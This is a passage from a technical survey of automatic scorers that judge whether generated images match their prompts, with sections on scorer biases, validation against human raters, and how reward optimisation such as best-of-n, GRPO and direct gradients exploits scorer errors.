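| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
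| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

The arithmetic mean is within about two points of the human scores for the six newest generators. The geometric mean is too high for all eight generators, by 13.6 points for Gemini and 7.0 for Qwen-Image. Partial credit for failed prompts explains why the geometric mean is too high, but not why the excess is nearly twice as large for Gemini, since people gave the two generators similar scores for atoms.

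The uneven excess affects comparisons between generators. Human raters put Gemini ahead of Qwen-Image by 4.2 points, while the geometric mean puts it ahead by 10.8. The raters labelled only half of the benchmark's prompts, so chance may account for some of the difference. Soft-TIFA ranks the generators in nearly the same order as the raters, except that it places Flux.1-dev below both Stable Diffusion 3 models. The geometric mean must be corrected with human labels before it can be used to report how often a generator gets a whole prompt right.

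### How the methods compare on single images

The human labels for GenEval 2 also show how well each scorer separates correct images from incorrect ones. With Qwen3-VL-8B answering the questions, AUROC was 94.5% for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, 93.0% for Soft-TIFA with the arithmetic mean, 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA.

The baseline for these figures should be higher than 50%, because prompt length alone predicts much of the outcome. People accepted 58% of Gemini's images for prompts with three atoms but only 4% for prompts with ten. The acceptance rates for each length imply that a program that ignored the image and gave shorter prompts higher scores would have an AUROC of about 75% on Gemini's images. The scorers are clearly better than that, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 50% suggests.

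Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore comes mostly from images generated from longer, rewritten prompts, where its AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 90.5% for VQAScore. On images generated from the original prompts, Soft-TIFA scored 94.2% and VQAScore 93.5%. Which method scores higher also depends on the model that answers the questions. With GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 91.2% to Soft-TIFA's 90.6%, though it is unclear exactly what the probabilities GPT-4o returns represent.

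The test also favors Soft-TIFA, because Soft-TIFA's questions cover the same atoms as the raters' checklist. If raters had given one verdict on the whole image, they might have been more forgiving about a slightly wrong position, for instance, and agreed better with VQAScore.

Results on other data support this caution. Ramos and colleagues ran several scorers on Qwen3.5-27B. The table's first three result columns are rank correlations with human ratings, and the last two are percentages. NegBench, the negation test on which CLIP did badly, has four captions to choose from for each photograph, so random guessing would score 25%.

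| Scorer | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Winoground group score | NegBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA, AM | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 64.8 | 19.1 |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 74.5 | 86.9 |

VQAScore is well ahead of Soft-TIFA on GenAI-Bench and behind it on TIFA160. This version of Soft-TIFA uses yes/no questions written by a language model instead of the original templates, so the table doesn't contradict the GenEval 2 result. It does show that splitting the prompt into separate questions isn't always better. Separate questions suit prompts that list many independent details, while a single question suits prompts whose meaning depends on how the parts fit together, as in Winoground.

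Older results fit the same pattern. With LLaVA-1.5 answering the questions, Lin and colleagues found a Winoground group score of 29.8% for VQAScore, while TIFA and DSG both scored 15.5%, slightly below chance. The gap was much smaller on images for DrawBench prompts, which rely less on word order, with an AUROC of 82.2% for VQAScore and 78.8% for DSG.

DEPICT averages a VQAScore with a score from separate questions. The two scores ranked 19% of image pairs on GenAI-Bench differently, so each can correct some of the other's errors. DEPICT beats the best other scorer by more than chance would explain on GenAI-Bench, but not on TIFA160 or RichHF-18K.

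### Agreement on newer generators

Replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't end benchmark drift. Kamath and colleagues tested this with three question-answering models from one family: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). They calculated AUROC for each of the eight image generators.

VQAScore separated correct from incorrect images well for generators released before the question-answering model, but increasingly badly for those released after it. Soft-TIFA's performance declined less. Moving from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL raised VQAScore's pooled AUROC from 87.0% to 92.4% and Soft-TIFA's only from 93.0% to 94.5%, so Soft-TIFA depended much less on having a recent model.

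Kamath and colleagues suggest that when a kind of image is unfamiliar, a narrow question, such as how many cows there are, is easier to answer than one about a long prompt. Another possible explanation is that newer generators make fewer mistakes per image, so an incorrect image may have only one wrong atom out of eight. A question about the whole prompt could miss that atom even if the image looked entirely familiar. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but comparing images from old and new generators with the same number of wrong atoms would help.

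The evidence for Soft-TIFA's stability also covers a short period. The newest generators in the study came out in August 2025, a month before Qwen3-VL, so the study could not test whether Qwen3-VL loses agreement on generators released after it. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may drift over a longer period.

### A preference for yes

A tendency to answer "Yes" is a risk for scorers that mostly ask yes/no questions. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on paired questions, about half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer. The model answered "Yes" more than 90% of the time on three of the six benchmarks, including Winoground and SugarCrepe.

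They traced part of the bias to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the model's next step. In the last quarter of the model's layers, much of the attention went to the fixed text that comes before the image. Moving that attention to the image and the question made the model answer "Yes" less often and more than doubled the share of Winoground pairs on which it gave two correct answers. Removing the attention without moving it had little effect.

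The bias towards "Yes" also appears in models newer than LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. *VaPR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "Yes" on NaturalBench, even where "No" was correct. The paper's training method reduced the bias so far that its models answered "No" more often than "Yes". A scorer built on such a model would wrongly pass fewer images but probably wrongly fail more.

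If the bias raised every probability without changing their order, the ranking of images would stay the same and only the pass mark would need to change. The bias does more harm if it is stronger for some questions than for others. Asking "How many cats are in the image?" avoids the bias, because the expected answer is a number. About a third of the questions in TIFA's benchmark offer choices other than yes and no, and Soft-TIFA asks open questions about counts and colours.

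### Prompts whose correct answer is no

DSG and Soft-TIFA score low on NegBench because of their scoring rule, not the model's ability to recognize what is in the image. For the prompt "a street with no bench", a generated question might be "Is there a bench?" If the image is correct, the model should answer "No". But both scorers, as Ramos and colleagues ran them, count "Yes" as the correct answer to every question, so an image with a bench scores higher. On negated captions, the correct answer to 87% of the generated questions was "No". VQAScore does much better because its one question includes the word "no".

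DEPICT solves this by asking every question twice, once about the image and once about the prompt without the image. Let $p_v$ and $p_t$ be the two probabilities of "Yes". Ignoring any other answers, the score for a question is

$$a = p_v\,p_t + (1 - p_v)(1 - p_t),$$

which is high when the two answers agree. For a correct image of a street with no bench, $p_v$ might be 0.05 and $p_t$ 0.02. The old rule gives the question 0.05, and the new one gives it 0.93. With the same questions, this change raised accuracy on NegBench from 19% to 88%.

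The test used photographs, so it doesn't show how the rule performs on generated images. The same model also answers both versions of the question. Ramos and colleagues point out that if the model tends to report a bench on every street, it may make the same mistake twice, and its two wrong answers will then agree.

### Typical counts in place of actual ones

Prior knowledge of familiar objects can lead a vision-language model to answer counting questions incorrectly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they counted correctly 17.05% of the time, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version.

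Yes/no questions hardly helped. When the image showed an animal with five legs and the question was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models usually answered "Yes". Their average accuracy on such questions fell from 100% on unaltered images to 25.11% on altered ones. VQAScore uses the same kind of yes/no question. People also found some of the altered images hard, and their accuracy under a time limit ranged from about 45% to 96%.

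*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images. Each pair had a typical image and an altered one that differed only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the typical images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while a majority vote of 25 people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time, which is more than poor counting alone would explain. The best model reached 64.6% on the altered images, so newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it.

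The models made more errors when parts were missing than when there were extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed, such as a four-legged animal with three legs, and for 22% to 36% of images with a part added. Accuracy on altered images also fell as the number of parts grew, from 69% for two to 20% for seven or more.

The information needed to count correctly seems to reach the model, since a simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of the models' image encoders identified the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background raised the models' counting accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, presumably because it made the subject less recognisable. Alzahrani and colleagues got smaller gains from milder measures: 4.3 points from warning the models that counts might be unrealistic, and 3.8 points from letting four of them reason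 before answering.

This bias toward usual counts should matter little for "three cats to the left of a red bench", because cats have no usual number. It matters when a prompt specifies how many parts a familiar thing has. If the prompt asks for a dog with five legs and the generator draws one correctly, the scorer may still report four legs and cause a false fail. If the prompt is "a dog with four legs" and the generator draws only three, the scorer may again report four and cause a false pass.

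### Answers taken from the question

A model can sometimes answer a question without using the image. The answer to "Is the grass green?" is the same for most images, so it reveals little about the one being scored. Questions generated from a prompt also hint at the expected answer, because they name what the image is supposed to show.

It is uncertain how much this bias affects current scorers. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" in their questions with general words such as "animal", and accuracy hardly changed, so for counts the bias comes mainly from recognising the subject in the image. Vo and colleagues found that adding the subject's name to an altered image lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, so words can strengthen the bias. Neither experiment used questions that a scorer had generated from a prompt. A developer could test such questions by removing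 the image and recording how often the model still gives the expected answer, since a question it can answer without the image is a poor test of what the image shows.

Text inside the image can also hint at an answer. In image C, the lettering that resembles "three" might raise the probability of "three" from 0.10 to 0.60, even though the image still shows two cats. Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean would then rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and its geometric mean from 0.62 to 0.88. The geometric mean penalizes a single wrong atom more heavily, but for the same reason it rises more when an image misleads the model about that atom.

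### Verbs

Most of these failures make a scorer too lenient, at least on ordinary prompts, but verbs can make it too strict. GenEval 2 includes prompts in which one animal chases, jumps over or plays with another. For the four newest generators in the study, people accepted an average of 65.0% of the verb atoms, while Soft-TIFA gave them an average score of 31.4%. Soft-TIFA followed the human scores much more closely for objects, attributes, counts and positions.

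Kamath and colleagues attribute the difference to the question-answering model's weaker grasp of such relations. A still image can also be ambiguous, since two animals running in the same direction could be in a chase or not. People may accept such an image as a match, while the model splits its probability between "Yes" and "No". Part of the gap would then come from uncertainty rather than firm rejections, but how much can't be determined from the average score alone.

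## Agreement with people, by kind of claim

Whether a scorer can replace human raters depends on the kind of claim being checked. In the GenEval 2 study, for example, the vision-language model agreed closely with people on colours but was far too strict on verbs. An overall agreement figure would not show this difference. The best evidence comes from studies that run several families of scorers on the same images and report results for each kind of claim.

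### Several families on the same images

Elfatairy and colleagues published such a study in October 2026. Thirty-six annotators labelled 600 generated images, with three annotators per image. They answered one yes/no question for each object and one for each statement. The statements concerned colour, material, relative size, direction, distance or depth, with 100 images for each category. Half the statements were negations, such as "a non-wooden bench".

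The study's own scorer works like GenEval but uses newer models. These include a model that estimates depth and, for judging colour and material, SigLIP 2, an embedding model similar to CLIP. The study compared this scorer with eight vision-language models and six similarity and preference scorers.

The table shows the detector-based scorer, CLIPScore, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the vision-language model that agreed most closely with the raters. Qwen3-VL-32B answered either a separate question about each object and statement or one question about the whole prompt. The counting row comes from the 2023 GenEval study. Rows that use different measures or images can't be compared.

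| Claim | Detector and rules | Qwen3-VL, separate questions | Qwen3-VL, one question | CLIPScore | Between raters | Measure | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly object presence | 0.643 | 0.763 | – | – | 0.733 | kappa | 600 generated, 2026 |
| Count | 82% | – | – | 73% | 90% | agreement | Stable Diffusion 2.1, IF-XL and web, 2023 |
| Colour | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.697 | 0.459 | 0.842 | tau | 100 generated, 2026 |
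| Material | 0.785 | 0.697 | 0.589 | −0.040 | 0.814 | tau | 100 generated, 2026 |
| Relative size | 0.723 | 0.573 | 0.472 | 0.090 | 0.788 | tau | 100 generated, 2026 |
| Direction | 0.653 | 0.617 | 0.479 | 0.211 | 0.658 | tau | 100 generated, 2026 |
| Near or far | 0.600 | 0.532 | 0.382 | 0.188 | 0.643 | tau | 100 generated, 2026 |
| Depth | 0.544 | 0.637 | 0.399 | 0.172 | 0.665 | tau | 100 generated, 2026 |
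| Negated statement | 0.564 | 0.607 | – | – | 0.597 | kappa | 600 generated, 2026 |

The 95% interval for each tau is about 0.26 wide, so in most rows the difference between the detector and Qwen3-VL-32B is too small to show which is better. The detector also had an advantage, because Elfatairy and colleagues set its thresholds using 140 of the same 600 images. The larger differences are more reliable. CLIPScore is well behind on every claim in the 2026 images, and a single question about the whole prompt works much better for colours than for positions.

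### Which scorer suits which claim

At least 70% of the claims in the first row are only about whether an object is present. When a claim in that row was true, the detector and Qwen3-VL-32B were each right about 96% of the time. When it was false, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 81% of the time and the detector 66%. The detector probably does worse on false claims because it accepts any object with a confidence of at least 0.03. Such a low threshold catches half-hidden objects but also lets in some that aren't there. A vision-language model is therefore the safer choice for object presence if it is important to avoid false passes.

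For counting, a detector agreed with people more than CLIPScore did in the 2023 figures, but these include no vision-language model and are based on images from old generators. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) combines detection with a vision-language model. To count the dice in an image, its scorer draws a box around each die, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the boxes, and redraws them if they are wrong. A short program then counts the boxes. On 117 hard questions, Gemini's answers matched the majority of three raters 68.4% of the time when it answered directly and 91.5% of the time when the boxes were marked first. The questions also covered tasks such as checking where a compass needle points, so these percentages don't measure counting alone.

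The marking step takes a lot of compute, and the whole evaluation averages 59.5 model calls per image. Marking also fails on some images, for instance when objects overlap too much to locate, and the scorer then leaves the task unscored. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their averages exclude more of their images.

Colour claims are the easiest of these to check automatically. Even PickScore reached a tau of 0.566, and CLIPScore's 0.459 is enough for a rough ranking. The detector-based scorer, which uses its own embedding model, did better, probably because it crops each object first, as GenEval does.

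For left, right, above and below, the detector and the separate questions both agree with people almost as well as a single rater does. The detector is weakest on depth, where its rules often can't decide. If two objects have similar estimated depths, the scorer reports no relation, so "in front of" fails and "not in front of" passes. This accounted for 55.5% of the passes on negated depth statements. Many of these passes may be correct, since neither of two side-by-side objects is in front of the other, but the evidence for them is weaker than when the scorer finds the opposite relation.

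For negated claims, the wording of the question matters as much as the choice of model. On negated statements, Qwen3-VL-32B had a kappa of 0.607 with the positive question ("is the bench wooden?", where the right answer was "no") and 0.435 with the negated one ("is the bench non-wooden?"). For InternVL3.5-38B, another vision-language model, kappa fell from 0.538 to 0.189. The two questions should always get opposite answers, but they did for 77.5% of the statements with Qwen3-VL-32B and only 40.7% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scorers should therefore use the positive question and treat "no" as the correct answer.

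Similarity and preference scorers are unsuitable for negation. The six in the study had taus between 0.205 and 0.491 on prompts with one positive statement, but between −0.222 and 0.207 on prompts with one negated statement. All these prompts required the object itself to be present, so the study doesn't test prompts such as "a street with no bench".

Claims about actions need human checks more than other claims do, because rules based on bounding boxes can't assess them and vision-language models may be too strict. A developer could still use a vision-language model to flag likely mismatches and have raters review them.

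A scorer can check rendered text by transcribing it and comparing the result with the requested words. VPEval, one of four scorers examined in *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall and colleagues, 2024), includes optical character recognition to do this. Transcription errors are easy to inspect, and raters agree well when they check lettering word by word. But a recogniser biased towards real words may correct a malformed letter without flagging it, so agreement on ordinary documents doesn't guarantee agreement on generated images.

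### Trained evaluators

In DynEval (July 2026), Marjit and colleagues used one trained model for all kinds of claims. They fine-tuned small versions of Qwen3-VL on 250,000 evaluations by a much larger version, without human ratings. DynEval writes its own questions about the prompt and about image quality, scores each answer from 1 to 5, and weights consistency and quality equally.

Across seven sets of images with human ratings, the larger version of DynEval had the highest rank correlation with those ratings on five sets and trailed the GenEval 2 scorer on the other two. CLIPScore's correlation never exceeded 0.30. DynEval's lead does not reflect consistency alone, because raters who let an image's looks influence their alignment ratings would agree more with a scorer that also measures quality.

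A trained evaluator can also depend heavily on familiar data. The EvalMuse scorer, trained on about 40,000 human-rated images, had a correlation of 0.774 on EvalMuse's own images, compared with 0.488 for VQAScore. On T2I-Eval-Bench, the two were almost level at 0.358 and 0.335.

The paper also shows images that TIFA, EvalMuse and GenEval scored far from the human ratings. They gave low scores to some good-looking images and high scores to some distorted ones. These are selected examples without error rates, and a distorted image can still match its prompt.

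In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained their judge on labels from 80 professional annotators from art academies. They report a rank correlation of 0.92 with expert judgments. The judge also rates aesthetics, realism and creativity, so that figure doesn't show how well it agrees with experts on consistency.

### Whether the scorers use the image

A scorer can have a high average even if its scores depend little on the image. Ross and colleagues tested this with CLIPScore, TIFA, VPEval and DSG on real photographs and on images from four older generators. They used one language model to write the questions for the last three scorers and one vision-language model, BLIP-2, to answer most of them.

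Replacing each image with a random one sharply lowered every scorer's average, so the scorers do use the image. But when a text-only language model answered the questions without the image, the averages were only slightly below the originals. The expected answer to almost every question was "yes" or the first option listed, so a program that always gave those answers would also score well.

The two results are compatible because a random image gives the model evidence for answering "no", while a model without an image falls back on the likely answer. Averages also exaggerate how well the text-only version works, since it gives every image for the same prompt the same score and can't tell a correct image from an incorrect one. Its high average does show that a raw score of 80% means little without a baseline.

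Ross and colleagues also found correlations stronger than −0.9 between the number of questions and the score on COCO captions. They suggest that the question-writing step alone may predict the scores. That may be true for a prompt's average difficulty, but all images for one prompt get the same questions, so the number of questions can't be used to rank them.

The study correlated the scorers' results to test whether each adds information to the others. TIFA, VPEval and DSG correlated moderately to strongly with each other and much less with CLIPScore, so they measure something that CLIPScore does not, but running all three adds less information than it appears to. The three shared the same question writer and mostly the same answering model, which probably made their scores more alike than those of the original versions.

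Later work suggests that agreement with people depends heavily on the answering model. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, compared scorers on TIFA160, whose images come from five generators released by 2022. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Scorer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.276 |
| METEOR, which compares texts | 0.379 |
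| TIFA, with InstructBLIP answering | 0.460 |
| DSG, with PaLI answering | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, writing and answering its own questions | 0.658 |
| VQAScore, with CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.707 |
| VQAScore, with Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.746 |

Differences in difficulty between prompts may account for part of these correlations, as with prompt length in GenEval 2. Comparing only images made for the same prompt would remove that effect.

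### Scores that depend on who is pictured

The text "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify race or gender, so a consistency scorer should treat equally clear photographs of different doctors alike. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested this for CLIP, VQAScore, three preference scorers and an aesthetic predictor, using sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown.

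The scorers consistently favoured some groups. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. VQAScore ranked images of White people above those of Black people when the text was positive and below them when the text was negative. Scores for occupation prompts also followed the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics.

The researchers used such scores as rewards to adjust the random noise a generator starts from, leaving its weights unchanged. The prompts didn't mention race or gender. With ImageReward or HPS as the reward, more than 80% of the images that had shown Black people changed to show people a classifier labelled White. With CLIP, 26% of the images labelled female changed to male, and with ImageReward, 39% did.

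In a separate test, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexualised or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts were innocuous, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Many of these images would still have matched their prompts, so checking consistency alone would not have detected the change.

An ordinary agreement study can miss this bias too. If a scorer gives one correct image 0.92 and another 0.90, both pass, and the scorer agrees perfectly with raters. But if a training procedure compares images for the same prompt and rescales the differences, as DDPO does, that gap can determine which kind of image becomes more common. A developer should therefore compare both average scores and error rates between groups.

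### False passes, false fails and cost

Two scorers with similar kappas can make different errors. In the study by Elfatairy and colleagues, the raters rejected 394 of the 600 images and accepted the other 206. The vision-language models in the table answered separate questions.

| Scorer | Kappa | False passes | False fails | Seconds per image | GPU memory, GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and rules | 0.720 | 46 | 31 | 0.78 | 6.3 |
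| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.743 | 32 | 37 | 0.99 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.697 | 36 | 45 | 0.49 | 16.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.695 | 38 | 44 | 3.29 | 73.0 |

The detector mainly saves memory. Qwen3-VL-8B was faster with the average of 4.66 questions per image, but it takes longer as the number of questions grows. The measurements used a single H200 processor without batching, so a production system may be faster.

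In training, false fails discourage correct images and false passes encourage mismatches. If the detector's error rates stay fixed, false passes do the most damage on prompts that the generator has yet to learn. The detector passed 11.7% of the mismatches and failed 15.0% of the matches. At those rates, if the generator gets a hard prompt right only 5% of the time, the detector passes 4.2% of all images correctly and 11.1% wrongly, so 72% of the rewarded images are mismatches. If the generator is right 90% of the time, only 1.5% of the rewarded images are mismatches.

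### Validating a scorer on one's own images

Published figures come from other prompts and generators, so a developer needs labels for images from the model at hand. If the scorer agrees with the raters on a share $p$ of $n$ independent images, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a scorer agrees with people on 83% of 200 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 88%, or plus or minus 5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. If the 200 images cover five kinds of claims equally, each kind has only 40, and the interval at 83% grows to about plus or minus 12 points. A small study can therefore show that a scorer is roughly adequate overall without measuring precisely how well it judges one kind of claim, such as counting.

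The false-pass rate is often even less certain. If the generator is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 images contains only about 20 mismatches. If the scorer passes two of them, the estimated rate is 10%, but an exact 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. It is better to label extra images until the sample has, say, 100 mismatches, and to report the two error rates separately. A combined agreement rate would have to be reweighted to match the generator's normal output.

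To estimate agreement more reliably, the developer should choose the pass mark on one set of images and measure agreement on another. Different images for the same prompt often share the same error, so a set with one image per prompt gives more information than a set of the same size with several per prompt. To compare two scorers, the developer should run both on the same images, since only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their agreement rates. Having three raters label each image helps to separate scorer errors from careless labels. If a generator is trained against the scorer, the developer should collect new labels during training, because the generator's images change.

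## How optimisation seeks out a scorer's errors

A scorer can agree with people on nearly all the images a generator produces before it is trained on the scorer's reward, and still be a poor reward, because training can make rare, overrated images common. Image C, with its two cats and misleading lettering, is an example of an overrated image.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10% of a generator's images for a hard prompt are correct, and the scorer gives them 0.9. Another 89% are plainly wrong and get 0.04. The remaining 1% are exploits, which are wrong images that get 1.0, like image C. With a pass mark of 0.5, the scorer agrees with people on 99% of these images, and its AUROC is 98.9%. But the exploits have the highest score, so a procedure that only raised the reward would end up producing only exploits, and the scorer would then agree with people on none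 of the images.

Random noise in the scores does less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, considered a score that equals the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings an expected gain in true value of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

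If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true value, 80% of any gain in score is a gain in true value. The true value rises more slowly than the score, and it can fall only if the errors break these assumptions, for instance by being concentrated among the highest scores, as they are in the small model.

### Picking the best of n samples

The simplest way to use a scorer is to generate $n$ images for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. In the small model, this method picks an exploit whenever the $n$ images include one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$. It picks a correct image when there is at least one correct image and no exploit, which happens with probability $0.99^n-0.89^n$.

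Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this selection moves the outputs from the original distribution. For a new policy $\pi$ and the original policy $\pi_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. For the best of $n$, the usual formula is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. This formula assumes that no two outputs tie, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence can be lower. The small model has many ties, so the last column is an upper limit.

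| n | Correct | Plainly wrong | Exploits | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 33% | 63% | 4% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 4.55 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 images helps a great deal, but choosing among 256 gives worse results than not choosing at all. This method, called best-of-n, can make an image at most $n$ times as common as before, while training with the scorer as the reward has no such limit.

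### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO, from the 2023 captioning experiment, change the weights to make the steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. For an image $x_0$ that the generator produces from noise in $T$ steps, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x_0)-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right],$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward. Only the value of the score enters the formula, so any program that returns a number can serve as the reward, including a detector with fixed rules.

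A policy gradient can reinforce an exploit only after the generator has produced it. This gives limited protection because training generates so many images. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 images will probably not appear in a validation study, but a hundred training rounds of 256 images will include it at least once about 92% of the time, even if it becomes no more common during training. Exploits can also develop gradually. Faint lettering that raises the score slightly can lead to clearer lettering that raises it more. DDPO's mislabelled turtles show that a policy gradient can find an exploit in practice.

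### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now a common policy-gradient method for image generators, compares images made from the same prompt. It generates a group of $G$ images and gives image $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four images score 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.806. The mean is 0.803 and the standard deviation is 0.00187, so the advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would give exactly the same advantages.

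Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Pref-GRPO* that nearly equal scores lead to disproportionately large updates, because the size of the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. They call this an "illusory advantage". In their training runs, the preference scorer HPSv2 led to oversaturated images and UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark ones. They replace the scores with pairwise comparisons.

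Magnifying a small difference is useful when the image with 0.806 is the only one with three cats, because the large advantage then rewards the correct image. It does harm when all four images are correct, which happens more often as the generator improves. The remaining differences then come from style, lighting or noise, but the update is just as strong. A pass/fail reward avoids this, because four passes give four equal rewards and no image gets an advantage.

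Dividing by $\sigma$ also weakens any KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original model. Wang and colleagues leave the penalty out of their calculation. If it is included, a coefficient of $\beta$ on the rescaled rewards has about the same effect as a coefficient of $\beta\sigma$ on the raw scores. For the four scores above, a coefficient of 0.04 would act like 0.000075. The penalty therefore restrains the model least when the scores are closest together, which is when they are least likely to reflect real differences in consistency.

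### Gradients through the scorer

If the scorer is a neural network, a developer can calculate how its score would change with each pixel, and from that how it would change with each weight of the generator. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this method called DRaFT. It generates an image, scores it, carries the gradient back through the generation steps and adjusts the weights to raise the score. Carrying the gradient back through only the last few steps worked better than carrying it through all 50, apparently because gradients grew out of control over many steps.

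DRaFT, which uses the scorer's gradient, raised the score of an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Such gradients are powerful because an image has so many colour values, 786,432 at 512 by 512 pixels. To a first approximation, a small change along the gradient raises the score about 890 times (roughly the square root of 786,432) as much as a random change of the same size typically alters it. A pattern that people can barely see may therefore change the score noticeably, as long as the generator can learn to draw it.

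Clark and colleagues also used the method to deliberately fool a classifier. They gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when the classifier labelled the image "cat". The generator mostly kept the mouse's shape but added cat-like textures. People would still see a mouse, but the classifier relied on the texture.

Direct gradients need a reward that changes smoothly with the image. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes that this rules out pass/fail verdicts such as GenEval's. A detector's confidences can still be used. Clark and colleagues used a reward based on a detector's confidences and box areas to train a generator to add strawberries to bowls of fruit. That reward also favours bigger strawberries, which the prompt doesn't require.

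### Whether direct gradients are easier to exploit

*Advantage Weighted Matching* states that direct gradients carry a higher risk of reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a hypothesis from earlier work. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that ReFL, a direct-gradient method, quickly raised its ImageReward score but learned to produce over-detailed images with fine-grained noise. With DRaFT, another direct-gradient method, the images improved at first and then became nearly identical. These examples of reward hacking don't show that a policy gradient would have done better at the same reward.

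A fairer test compares the methods after they have reached the same reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with images from DDPO and from AlignProp, which uses direct gradients, that scored about 7 on an aesthetic predictor. Both methods had converged on a narrow range of styles, backgrounds and lighting. The paper describes policy gradients as less susceptible to over-optimisation but less efficient. It also found that raising DDPO's weight updates per round from 2 to 100 sped up learning but made over-optimisation worse. Some of the difference between the two families may therefore come from how aggressively they update the weights.

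Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (*ReDiF*, 2025) compared the two approaches with the same reward, starting weights and training budget. They trained a generator to produce in a few steps what the original generator produced in many, and measured image quality with FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). The table shows the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

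| Generator and reward | Policy gradient | Direct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model, CLIP only | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet model, four image encoders | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP only | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, four image encoders | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

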